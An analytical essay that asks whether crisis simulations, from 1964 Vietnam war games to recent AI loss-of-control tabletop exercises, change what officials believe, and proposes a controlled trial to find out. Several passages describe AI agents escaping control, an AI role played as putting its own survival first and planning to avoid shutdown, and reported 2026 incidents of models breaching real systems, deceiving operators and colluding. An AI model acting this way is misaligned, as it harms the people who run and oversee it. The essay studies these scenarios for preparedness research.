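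The SIGMA II-64 war game took place in September 1964, while President Lyndon Johnson's advisers were debating whether to bomb North Vietnam. Several of them favoured limited attacks that would gradually intensify until the North decided that supporting the Viet Cong guerrillas was not worth the damage. The players included McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser; General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force; and John McCone, the director of the CIA. In the game, the bombing began but North Vietnam did not back down, and Viet Cong activity increased.

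The SIGMA games predicted later events surprisingly well. According to Jacob Ganz of the Hoover Institution, they had American marines landing at Da Nang on 26 February 1965, ten days before the real landing, and predicted more than 500,000 American troops and large protests at home. They also predicted a long war that bombing would not win. That is more impressive than the close dates, because officials were already planning attacks on the North and players probably had those plans in mind.

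#### Who changed their minds

Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam*, report that McCone and George Ball, a senior State Department official, both wrote that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing. LeMay, Bundy and Defence Secretary Robert McNamara dismissed the games as useless and biased. There is no survey of their views from before the games, so we can't tell how much anyone changed their mind. As early as 1961, Ball had warned President Kennedy against sending troops, and the games may have given him a new argument for an opinion he already held.

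Some of the critics' objections were reasonable. LeMay's side complained that the games gave too little weight to air power, and the control team decided how much the bombing achieved. Jacquelyn Schneider, who chaired the panel, pointed out that several people on the communist team had commissioned or heard about research by RAND, an American research institute, that found the Viet Cong highly motivated. Their play therefore partly repeated what researchers had told them. The war confirmed the research, but in 1964 LeMay had no tested model he could use to check the control team's decisions.

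Players could also accept that gradual bombing would fail and still draw opposite conclusions about policy. The historian Mark Moyar told the panel that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, wanted to hit North Vietnam hard and immediately. To them, a game in which gradual bombing failed could be an argument for heavier bombing. Ball used the games to argue against bombing the North at all.

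#### Why the policy did not change

The United States began sustained bombing in March 1965. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to the president. The Los Angeles Times' *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985) does report some evidence that the president saw the results of a Pentagon game from the late summer of 1964, which may or may not be SIGMA II-64. Robert Johnson, the State Department official who led the study that included this game, thought the president had probably read them. Walt Rostow, who ordered the study, did read them and became one of the war's leading supporters.

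Robert Johnson argues that policymakers felt they had no alternative. They would not accept a negotiated settlement because they expected it to lead to an early communist takeover. His committee could not suggest another strategy that might prevent one. The CIA historian Harold Ford similarly writes that senior officials saw bombing as the only hope of stopping morale in South Vietnam from collapsing. H. R. McMaster, a historian and former national security adviser, told the Hoover panel that the president also wanted to avoid a controversial decision before the November election. If they are right, persuading a few more players that bombing would fail might not have changed the decision.

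### Dark Winter

Dark Winter took place over two days in June 2001 at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University designed it with several partner organisations. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, other former officials played his advisers, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. They had to respond to a smallpox attack on American cities with only about 12 million doses of vaccine for the whole country. The disease spread faster than they could contain it, and the vaccine was nearly gone when the exercise ended.

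The scenario assumed that each infected person would infect ten others. The designers argued that few Americans were still immune and cited a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia in which the disease spread fast. Critics replied that smallpox had usually spread more slowly, and British researchers who reanalysed historical outbreaks later in 2001 estimated four to six new infections per case. The difference grows quickly as the disease passes from person to person. After three rounds of infection, one case leads to the following number of new cases in the third round:

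at ten infections per case: 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000

at five infections per case: 5 × 5 × 5 = 125

With the lower figure, health workers would have had a much better chance of tracing and vaccinating the people around each patient. Players who concluded that 12 million doses could not contain an outbreak may therefore have learned this from an overly pessimistic assumption. But the players also argued over whether the federal government or the states should control quarantine and troops. That confusion was real and would have mattered in a slower epidemic too.

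Nunn and Keating described the exercise to Congress that summer. They were speaking as themselves, so their testimony is better evidence of their beliefs than anything they said during play, but it doesn't show that Dark Winter changed those beliefs. A few months earlier, Nunn had co-founded an organisation to reduce the threat from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, so he was presumably already worried about such attacks.

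By the end of 2001, the government had ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American. Dark Winter may have helped officials see what they needed, but the government had ordered 40 million doses before the exercise, and the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters came between the exercise and the later orders. Without those attacks, it would be easier to judge how much the exercise influenced the government.

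### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, about 950 people from the British government, the health service and local emergency teams spent three days responding to an imaginary flu pandemic. Unlike the players of Dark Winter, most of them, including ministers, did the jobs they would have done in a real pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans and resources could not cope with a severe pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons.

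The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in its first report, in 2024, that by June 2020, several months into the real pandemic, the government had completed work on only eight of the 22 lessons. Much of the work had stopped because officials had to prepare in case Britain left the European Union without a deal.

Cygnus had some practical results. Officials drafted emergency legislation after the exercise, and the government drew on it when it wrote the Coronavirus Act in 2020. The exercise may have had more effect on tasks that a small team could finish quickly, such as drafting a law to keep until it was needed, than on extra capacity in care homes, which needs money and staff every year.

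The Inquiry also criticised the government for preparing mainly for influenza, and Cygnus was a flu exercise. Participants could learn a lot about the weaknesses of the flu plan without asking whether a different disease would need a different plan. A questionnaire about flu preparedness, given before and after the exercise, would not have revealed this gap.

Nobody surveyed the participants' beliefs, but disbelief does not seem to have been the main obstacle after Cygnus. The government accepted in its own report that the plans were inadequate, but moved its staff to something more urgent. With SIGMA, by contrast, important players rejected the result.

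### What AI crisis exercises have recorded

The best-documented AI crisis exercises come from RAND, its European branch and the designers of Intelligence Rising. There are also shorter accounts of single sessions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes playing in a simulation based on *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI that surpasses humans arrives by the end of 2027. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) summarises an exercise in Washington about a possible loss of control at an AI company. The records differ in who took part and what the organisers kept:

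| Exercise | Who took part | What was recorded | Views before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues | 50 people in four runs, including 17 current or former US officials | Notes on the discussion | The published method does not include a survey |
| European exercises, Shamir and colleagues | 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France | Issues discussed and priorities identified | The published summary mentions no survey |
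| Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Mostly students, trainees, think tanks and companies, in 43 games | Forms and recollections from three facilitators | A separate evaluation of participants was still forthcoming in 2025 |
| *AI 2027* simulation, Adler | About a dozen people with experience in areas such as AI and national security | One player's account | The account mentions no survey |
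| Washington exercise, Institute for Security and Technology | People attending a symposium on emerging technologies | A summary and one attendee's comment | The summary mentions no survey |

#### RAND's Infinite Potential series

The Robot Insurgency scenario is part of a series called Infinite Potential. Rich Girven of RAND reports that his team ran 52 exercises, using nine scenarios, in about a year up to autumn 2025. In one scenario, China announces a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. An American company then claims to have already built it.

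Players spent more than 1,400 hours in these two-hour exercises, which amounts to about 700 attendances, or an average of 13 to 14 players per exercise. If everyone had answered the same question before and after, RAND could have detected an average change as small as about 0.1 standard deviations. That would be a more sensitive test than most of the climate evaluations, though it would still need a control group.

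The missing survey is not a failure by RAND's own standards, because its exercises are meant to find out what information, capabilities and plans a government would want in a crisis. Notetakers record the needs that players state and those that their discussions only imply, and analysts later compare the notes from several runs. Some of the published findings are therefore the analysts' interpretations of what players said.

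In the four Robot Insurgency runs, players could not agree on a response to the first cyberattack until they decided who was behind it. They wanted to prepare for military action around Taiwan if China was responsible, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if an AI agent had escaped human control. They did not think the United States could do both. Many players also said the United States lacked the tools to respond to the runaway AI agents in the second turn.

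The mix of players makes these conclusions harder to interpret. Eleven of the 17 current or former officials were in the fourth run, which had no analysts. The other six were among the 39 players in the other three runs. Smith and colleagues mostly report what "participants" thought across all four runs, so it is often unclear whether former deputy secretaries agreed with junior analysts. RAND also looked for officials who had worked on AI or expressed an interest in it, so their views may not be typical of their departments.

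#### Cabinet exercises in three European countries

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, ran the European exercises, whose participants were all senior officials. The crisis involved criminal misuse of AI rather than loss of control. Players learn that criminals are using FlowGPT, an AI model from a company their own government has funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival releases an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone can download and run, so putting pressure on the first company no longer solves the problem.

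Officials wanted independent experts who could test AI models, because in the scenario they had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. They also wanted international agreements that could take effect quickly. These requests are sensible, but they closely follow the difficulties the organisers wrote into the plot, so a different plot might have led to different requests.

According to Shamir and colleagues, players spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold. This finding depends less on what players said they wanted, since the organisers could observe the delay directly. Another finding was that national agencies had no basic assessment of how exposed critical systems were to AI-enabled attacks. That is a claim about the world outside the exercise, and someone could check it by asking the agencies.

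#### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising's designers want to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so a survey of players' beliefs would be especially useful. Gruetzemacher and colleagues instead studied what the facilitators had learned. Three facilitators, all co-authors of the study, each listed their conclusions from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. They then grouped these conclusions in a session led by a fourth co-author, who had not facilitated any of the games.

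To jog their memories, the facilitators had forms they had filled in after only 17 of the 43 games. The forms described events in the games, such as agreements between states or the theft of secrets. The facilitators had also been exchanging lessons for years, so their three sets of answers are not independent.

Many players probably knew the subject well already, so the game could raise their awareness only slightly. In at least 25 games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Groups from universities, training courses and student societies account for another 22. AI companies arranged four games, and the list of groups has no separate category for governments. The study is therefore weak evidence of how the game would affect a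 minister who is new to the subject.

Governments repeatedly reacted slowly and fell behind the companies. The designers partly built this in by writing rules under which companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early. Players can still choose to act early, and it is interesting that they usually didn't. But a player who leaves convinced that real governments will fall behind has learned this partly from the designers' assumptions, much as Dark Winter's players learned about the spread of smallpox.

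The changes of belief that the study records are the facilitators' own. In a preprint of the study, Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they became much more worried about a race to build advanced AI, and especially that it could lead to war. They also became more accepting of the idea that China might "win" such a race, if an agreement protected the independence of Western states.

These changes are hard to attribute to the game. ChatGPT came out during the same four years, and many people who had never played became more worried about AI. Each facilitator had also run 15 to 20 games, deciding the results of players' actions. Facilitators who spend years explaining aloud how an AI race leads to conflict may persuade themselves, as the early role-playing experiments would suggest, but an official who plays for one afternoon has a very different experience.

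### What players say in a role and what they believe

These records consist almost entirely of what people said and did while playing. Several of the exercises show that what players say during play can differ greatly from their own opinions.

In the 1964 game that the Los Angeles Times describes, General Earle Wheeler led the team playing North Vietnam. He refused to give in to American bombing and sent more troops south. Outside the game, he chaired the Joint Chiefs, who wanted to bomb the North hard. He could play a determined enemy convincingly without concluding that heavier bombing would fail. Schneider thinks another official, John McNaughton, played the communist side in both of that year's SIGMA games. McMaster told the same panel that McNaughton argued in 1964 that the United States should be seen to have fought even if it lost, like a good doctor whose patient dies. McNaughton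 may well have believed the game's warning and still supported going to war.

In Adler's simulation, he played the AI, but the rules left its values to a dice roll. The roll produced an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity when the two conflicted. Any plan he made to protect the AI from being shut down followed from that instruction. Such a plan shows how an intelligent person thinks an AI with those values might behave, but it is not evidence that real systems will have them, or that Adler came to think so. He writes that he already believed, as the organisers do, that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended.

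Players also act as they expect the people they portray would act. In Intelligence Rising, players running AI companies often promised governments that they would put safety first and then neglected it. They may have done this because they thought real executives would, because the rules rewarded speed, or because they wanted to win. None of these reasons implies that a player thinks neglecting safety is acceptable. If the players were real AI executives, it would be worth asking which reason applied, but researchers couldn't tell from notes of the game.

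A player's own views can also affect how she plays. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Statements made in a role therefore mix the player's opinions with her idea of the role. The debating experiments suggest that arguing for an assigned side can then shift those opinions.

#### Judgements that depend on the scenario

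Even when players speak for themselves, they usually accept the scenario for the sake of discussion. In Robot Insurgency, players said it might be nearly impossible to respond once AI agents had spread around the world. Their judgement is conditional on that spread and doesn't indicate how likely it is, which is probably what an organiser hoping to raise concern would most like to know.

The two beliefs combine in a simple way:

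chance of an uncontrolled crisis = chance of a crisis × chance that the response fails

Suppose an official thinks there is a 2% chance that AI agents will take over much of the country's infrastructure in the next five years, and a 50% chance that the government would fail to stop them if they did. She therefore puts the chance of both at 1%. During an exercise, she learns that nobody has the authority to disconnect the affected systems, and she raises the second figure to 90%. Her estimate of the chance of both rises to 1.8%, although she thinks a takeover is no more likely than before.

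This could be the most useful thing she learns, because she can check the legal position the next day and try to change it. But if the organisers only ask whether she is more worried, they can't tell whether the cause was this discovery or a vivid story that made the crisis feel more likely. If they rely on notes, they may quote her as saying the government would be overwhelmed, which readers may take as a prediction.

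#### Comments after the exercise

Comments players make after leaving their roles are closer to what an evaluator needs. After the Washington exercise, attendee Peter Huang said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. He added that a plan covering every possible threat seemed impossible, and that workshops like this were a valuable place to start. He expressed a belief about current preparedness and some pessimism about improving it, but he is only one attendee, and the organisers chose to publish his comment. He may also have thought the same before he arrived.

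The Institute for Security and Technology concludes more broadly that the simulation showed current ways of responding to crises may not be ready for AI. An invented scenario cannot establish this by itself. It can show that participants did not know of a plan, but the departments concerned would have to confirm whether one exists. A symposium audience might be unaware of a classified plan, or a real official might discover that the plan everyone assumed she had was never written.

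One step in RAND's exercises comes closer to recording beliefs. At the end of the second turn, the facilitator asks players to look back at their first decisions, and in some sessions they also discuss what the government could have done beforehand. Players answer aloud, in front of colleagues who may outrank them, and there is no record of their earlier opinions to compare with their answers.

Ball's writing about Vietnam is much stronger evidence of what a player believed. In 1964, he asked the secretary of state why the government was considering an air attack when a recent war game had shown that it would not work. He wrote this as himself, after the game, to argue against a policy that powerful colleagues supported. An official who cited an AI exercise in a budget request or an internal objection would leave similar evidence. Researchers could look for it without asking her to fill in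 a form.

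## What AI crisis exercises can be expected to change

The published records of AI crisis exercises don't show whether players changed their minds, so expectations must rest mostly on the climate and policy evaluations. Those suggest that officials and executives will probably learn where plans and powers are missing and feel more urgency for a while. It is uncertain whether they will favour different policies. There is little evidence that an exercise alone leads people to act, and a scenario gives them almost no reason to change their estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

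### How far the climate evidence carries over

World Climate players get their results from a model that reproduces temperature records since 1850, but AI scenarios have no comparable record to be checked against. Smith and colleagues describe artificial general intelligence as hypothetical and note that people still disagree about what it is. Their scenarios are set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like today's.

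Forecasts of the technology are also disputed. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports a survey of 111 American national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology. The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain by 2032, and AI far beyond that level by 2038. Twenty respondents thought AI would never get far beyond human level, and some rejected how the question was framed.

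An exercise can show that a response plan is missing. If nobody in the room knows who can order a data centre to shut down, that gap may be real whether or not an AI system ever escapes. But the exercise cannot by itself show that an escape is likely, since it happened only because a writer put it in the script.

The results that depend on En-ROADS or C-ROADS are the least transferable to AI crisis exercises, because no tested model can show officials what would stop a runaway AI agent. The New England town role-plays are a closer match because they raised concern without such a model, but they drew on local climate projections and on hazards that coastal communities already knew.

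### Where officials start

Organisers need to know what officials believe before an exercise, and the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues is a useful baseline. Respondents' median estimate of the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Most respondents gave a less than 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, while 26% put the chance at 10% or higher.

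People have already overstated these results. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili saying at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, so at least half of them thought the chance was a third or less.

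The respondents also differ from typical officials. The institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, also supported the survey. Officials with no background in AI may start with lower estimates or none.

The spread of these estimates is a bigger problem than the median for an organiser who hopes to raise them. If one official says 15% and another says 75%, they can't both be right. An exercise that adds ten points to each leaves them just as far apart, and nobody can tell which official moved closer to the truth.

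The survey also shows which questions leave room for change. Almost everyone (96%) agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, so an exercise could hardly raise support for that rule. Opinion was much more divided on whether AI development should favour speed or safety: 29% leaned towards speed, 32% towards safety and 38% wanted a balance.

### What is likely to change

#### Knowledge of how a crisis unfolds and who decides

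Players should learn most about how a crisis unfolds in practice. In the En-ROADS sessions for decision-makers, beliefs about particular policies changed much more than the importance people attached to climate change. The planners in the highway exercise discovered that many obstacles were organisational rather than scientific. Ministers and executives can also take a full part, because tabletop exercises are accessible to people without technical training, as Borchers et al. (2026) point out in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*.

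Players in AI exercises have already faced problems of this kind. In the Robot Insurgency runs, players wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure but did not know which infrastructure that was, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors instead. In the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe, acting against the government-funded AI company meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a national asset. A briefing could mention both problems, but in the exercises players had to make the decisions themselves and hear colleagues object.

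Exercises need to be specific to teach experienced officials anything. Respondents to the survey already thought that the government had no mechanism for acting on a warning that humans were losing control of an AI system, so an exercise that only repeated this would add little. They may not know which office would receive the warning, which law would let it act, or how long approval would take. Organisers can ask about these things before and after the exercise and mark the answers against a key that lawyers have checked, because without a key they can only measure how confident players feel.

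#### A sense of urgency

Participants will probably feel more urgency on the day of the exercise. Urgency rose by 0.38 standard deviations in World Climate, and worry rose by 0.28 in the Climate Action Simulation. Neither study had a control group, and halving both gains as a rough allowance for that leaves an effect of about 0.15 to 0.2. The effect could be smaller among people who already work on AI risk.

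It is uncertain how much of any change would last six months, because the climate follow-up apparently had no control group either. Some players might also become discouraged, especially if the session ends with AI agents still out of control.

The people with the most to gain from an AI exercise may not attend. Several survey respondents complained that others in their field were too slow, and one wrote, "They think they have time to act, react, and plan." Someone who writes that will readily accept an invitation, but the colleagues she is describing may not.

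#### The estimated probability of catastrophe

Players may well give a higher probability of catastrophe after a gripping session, but organisers shouldn't count that as a success. Evidence should raise an estimate only if it is more likely to appear when the danger is real than when it isn't. Bayes' rule expresses this as a formula:

new estimate = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the old estimate, a is the chance of seeing the evidence if the danger is real, and b is the chance of seeing it if the danger is not real. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will be too hard to contain, so p is 0.1. The organisers would have written the same scenario whether or not the danger is real, so a and b are both 1, and her estimate should stay at 10%.

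A participant may have good reasons other than the exercise's story to change her beliefs. A specialist she trusts might explain why the scenario is plausible, or she might discover that the government's response would fail. These reasons come from the specialist's argument and the checked facts, and she could have learned both without the story.

The climate evaluations measured worry and knowledge but not the perceived probability of catastrophe, so they don't show how far players in an AI crisis exercise would change their estimates of how likely catastrophe is. In his account of one exercise, *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler says that playing a misaligned AI gave him an interesting perspective on how such a system would try to succeed, which is a lesson about how a crisis could unfold rather than how likely one is.

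#### Policy preferences

AI crisis exercises are likely to raise support for narrow preparations, such as an agreed threshold for declaring a crisis, because players experience the lack of them directly. The effect on broader preferences is harder to predict. Students who used En-ROADS changed their ratings of general policy measures but not of real government proposals, and the SIGMA players drew opposite conclusions from the same failed bombing campaign.

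AI crisis exercises could easily shift participants' views in opposite directions too, leaving average support for regulation the same. An official who finds that her government cannot test a company's model might want to slow the company down, while her colleague might want the government to build better models itself, and faster.

Preferences can also depend on details of the plot. Shamir and colleagues report that public funding and procurement could give governments leverage to obtain more information from AI developers. That is a natural conclusion if the scenario has the government funding the developer. Such leverage is much less useful when the developer is a foreign company that takes no public money, or when anyone can already download the model.

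#### Action

Exercises are most likely to lead to action when somebody has already prepared the next step. After Exercise Cygnus, officials drafted emergency legislation but left most of the 22 lessons unfinished. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, took a more modest approach. Its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises with companies and international partners, and a plan to put the lessons into a playbook for jointly handling AI security incidents. Anyone can check whether the playbook exists, but that wouldn't show that companies will share information faster in an emergency.

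Organisers should also ask whether a conversation would achieve as much as an exercise. ControlAI, a campaign group, began briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024 about the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI, and asked them to support a public statement. According to ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, parliamentarians themselves attended 126 of the first 140 briefings, and only their staff attended the rest.

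*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that about three ControlAI employees worked on advocacy in the UK. Two debates in the House of Lords followed, and in March 2026 a group of MPs from several parties proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, to a cybersecurity bill. The debates might have happened anyway, and politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who refuse. But the campaigners asked for one specific thing and could count how many politicians did it. A two-hour exercise for 18 officials takes 36 hours of their combined time, so it should achieve something that a briefing doesn't.

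### What the incidents of 2026 add

Supporters of AI exercises can reply that their scenarios are now partly based on real incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite several cases that became known in July and August in which AI models went outside their tests and acted against real systems. They conclude that AI can carry out a hack from start to finish, deceive human operators and collude in secret.

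This is a good reply, because real incidents can satisfy Bayes' rule when a scenario can't. Suppose the official with the 10% estimate thinks that such an incident had a 60% chance of happening by now if advanced AI is too hard to contain, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her estimate should rise to 25%:

(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25

The incident justifies this rise, and she could have read about it without taking part in an exercise. An exercise might still help by making her read the report closely and discuss it with people who understand it.

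The incidents are strong evidence for the part of a typical scenario in which AI agents breach real systems that nobody intended them to attack, but much weaker evidence for the parts in which agents spread around the world, take over factories and resist a coordinated shutdown. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ask what instructions the models received, since a badly specified test can make a model appear to misbehave. They also ask whether the cluster of incidents reflects a shared threshold in AI capability or a coincidence. If similar testing mistakes caused several incidents, those incidents should count for less than the same number of independent ones.

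Incident reports could also make scenarios more realistic. A writer can take the time between a breach and its discovery from a real case, and a facilitator can draw on real cases when deciding whether a player's countermeasure works. Such a scenario is still far from a tested model, but players could compare part of it with something that happened.

#### News as a confounder

The incidents also make before-and-after surveys much harder to interpret. The institute's survey closed on 15 July, and OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. The median of 33% therefore reflects opinion before most respondents could have heard the news, and it may be too low for an exercise held in the autumn. In Mauro's newsletter, Tkeshelashvili warns that a lot has happened since the survey closed. Several respondents said their forecasts had already shortened in the months before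 the survey.

For example, if players' average estimate rose from 33% in early July to 45% in August, and the average among similar officials who did not play rose from 33% to 42%, the exercise would account for only 3 points of the players' 12-point rise.

News can also prompt actions that look like effects of an exercise. After the Hugging Face incident, a congressional subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. If one of those officials had recently taken part in an AI exercise, its organisers might have attributed the official's action to the exercise.

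A control group deals with most of this, but the result may still depend on timing. An exercise might prepare players to take later news more seriously, as acting out a cancer diagnosis may have done for smokers. The difference between players and controls would then be a real effect of the exercise, but it might not appear in a month with less news. Evaluators should therefore publish the dates of each session and survey and repeat the comparison at different times.

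### Designing a better exercise

Organisers should vary the scenario. Smith and colleagues found that Robot Insurgency players disagreed about the response until they knew who was to blame, but favoured some measures whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised. Different groups could play versions with different culprits, including one in which the loss of control is a false alarm. Recommendations that players make in every version depend less on one scenario writer's assumptions.

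The Institute for Security and Technology's Washington exercise used ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control, so its players faced the uncertainty a real official would. They also studied the institute's research on AI risks before the scenario began. Organizers of a session like this need to give the first questionnaire before the reading, or they will miss any change the reading caused.

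Players should also switch roles halfway through, for example from AI executive to regulator. This might reduce the bias that comes from arguing only one side, but it hasn't been tested, so organisers should still assign the first role at random and record it.

The debriefing should separate what the writer assumed from what the group found out. A facilitator could go through the main statements from the session like this:

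| Statement | Where it came from | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents have spread through networks worldwide | The writer's assumption | Ask specialists how likely it is and what evidence they have |
| The group could not choose a response until it knew who had attacked | What the players did | See whether other groups get stuck at the same point |
| The government has no plan for shutting down infected machines | What the players believe about the real world | Ask the departments responsible |

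Players could then write down separate estimates of the chance of such a crisis and the chance that the government would fail to contain it. Organisers could see which estimate had changed.

It also helps to ask what somebody could have done before the crisis, which RAND calls backcasting. In two of the Robot Insurgency runs, participants in this discussion raised concerns about how built-in shutdown switches in networked products would affect security and civil rights. An official who hears these objections in the exercise can prepare for them before proposing the switches to her department.

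Finally, each player should leave with one task that she has the authority to complete, and a deadline. "Improve preparedness for AI incidents" is too vague. One person could, however, "find out by 1 December which law allows us to disconnect a data centre", and the organisers could phone her the next day to check whether she has done it.

### A credible trial

A trial could test most of these expectations. Organisers would recruit groups of officials and randomly choose half of the groups to play straight away. The rest would be the comparison group, known as a waiting-list control. Everyone would answer the same questions at the start, just after the first groups play and six months later. The waiting groups would then play the same exercise.

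For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of d = 0.3, each arm of the trial (the players or the waiting list) needs

n = 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.3)² ≈ 174 people

This calculation assumes that people's answers are independent, but everyone in a session has the same facilitator and hears the same arguments. The within-session correlation measures how much more alike their answers are than those of people from different sessions. A correlation of 0.05 means that differences between sessions account for 5% of the variation in answers. With 18 people in each session, the sample has to grow by a factor known as the design effect:

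design effect = 1 + (18 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.85

174 × 1.85 ≈ 322 people per arm

That is about 18 sessions per arm, or 36 sessions and roughly 644 people in total. The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and a dominant participant or an unusually good facilitator could make it larger. At 0.10, each arm would need about 470 people. If the correlation is 0.05 but only 70% of participants answer the six-month survey, each arm needs about 393 people at the start, or 22 sessions.

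RAND ran 52 exercises in about a year, so running enough sessions is realistic. Finding enough officials is harder. The Institute for Security and Technology sent 350 invitations for a questionnaire that paid $150 and got 111 responses. The three European exercises had between 45 and 60 players altogether. A trial with three sessions of 18 in each arm could reliably detect only effects of about 0.73 or larger, and support for carbon pricing among En-ROADS participants rose by 0.58. Organisers in several countries would therefore need to ask the same core questions and pool their results.

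Evaluators can make the trial more sensitive by using the first survey to adjust for differences in where people started. In World Climate, the first and second urgency scores correlated at about 0.67. With the same correlation here, adjustment would reduce the sample needed by nearly half, to about 177 people or ten sessions per arm. Keeping all 36 sessions might be better, because the organisers could then detect an effect of about 0.22, and the likely rise in urgency is closer to 0.2 than to 0.3. The gain from adjustment would probably be smaller at six months, when people's answers are less closely related to their first ones.

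A change in knowledge is easier to detect than a change in the estimated chance of losing control. The answers to the survey's loss-of-control question imply a standard deviation of roughly 30 percentage points, so an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would shift the average by about nine points.

The waiting list would show how much officials' views changed because of news and repeated questions. Nobody would have to miss the exercise, which should make departments more willing to take part. Players might tell waiting colleagues about the scenario, which would reduce the difference between the arms. Assigning whole offices to one arm or the other would help. A larger trial should also include a third arm that receives only a briefing on the same facts.

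The six-month survey would test whether urgency had faded, and by then officials would have had time to act. Evaluators should look for actions that people in either arm could have taken, such as agreeing a written threshold for an AI emergency or naming the person who can order a shutdown. If they count only the tasks that players took home from the debriefing, officials on the waiting list will score zero because they won't have been to one.
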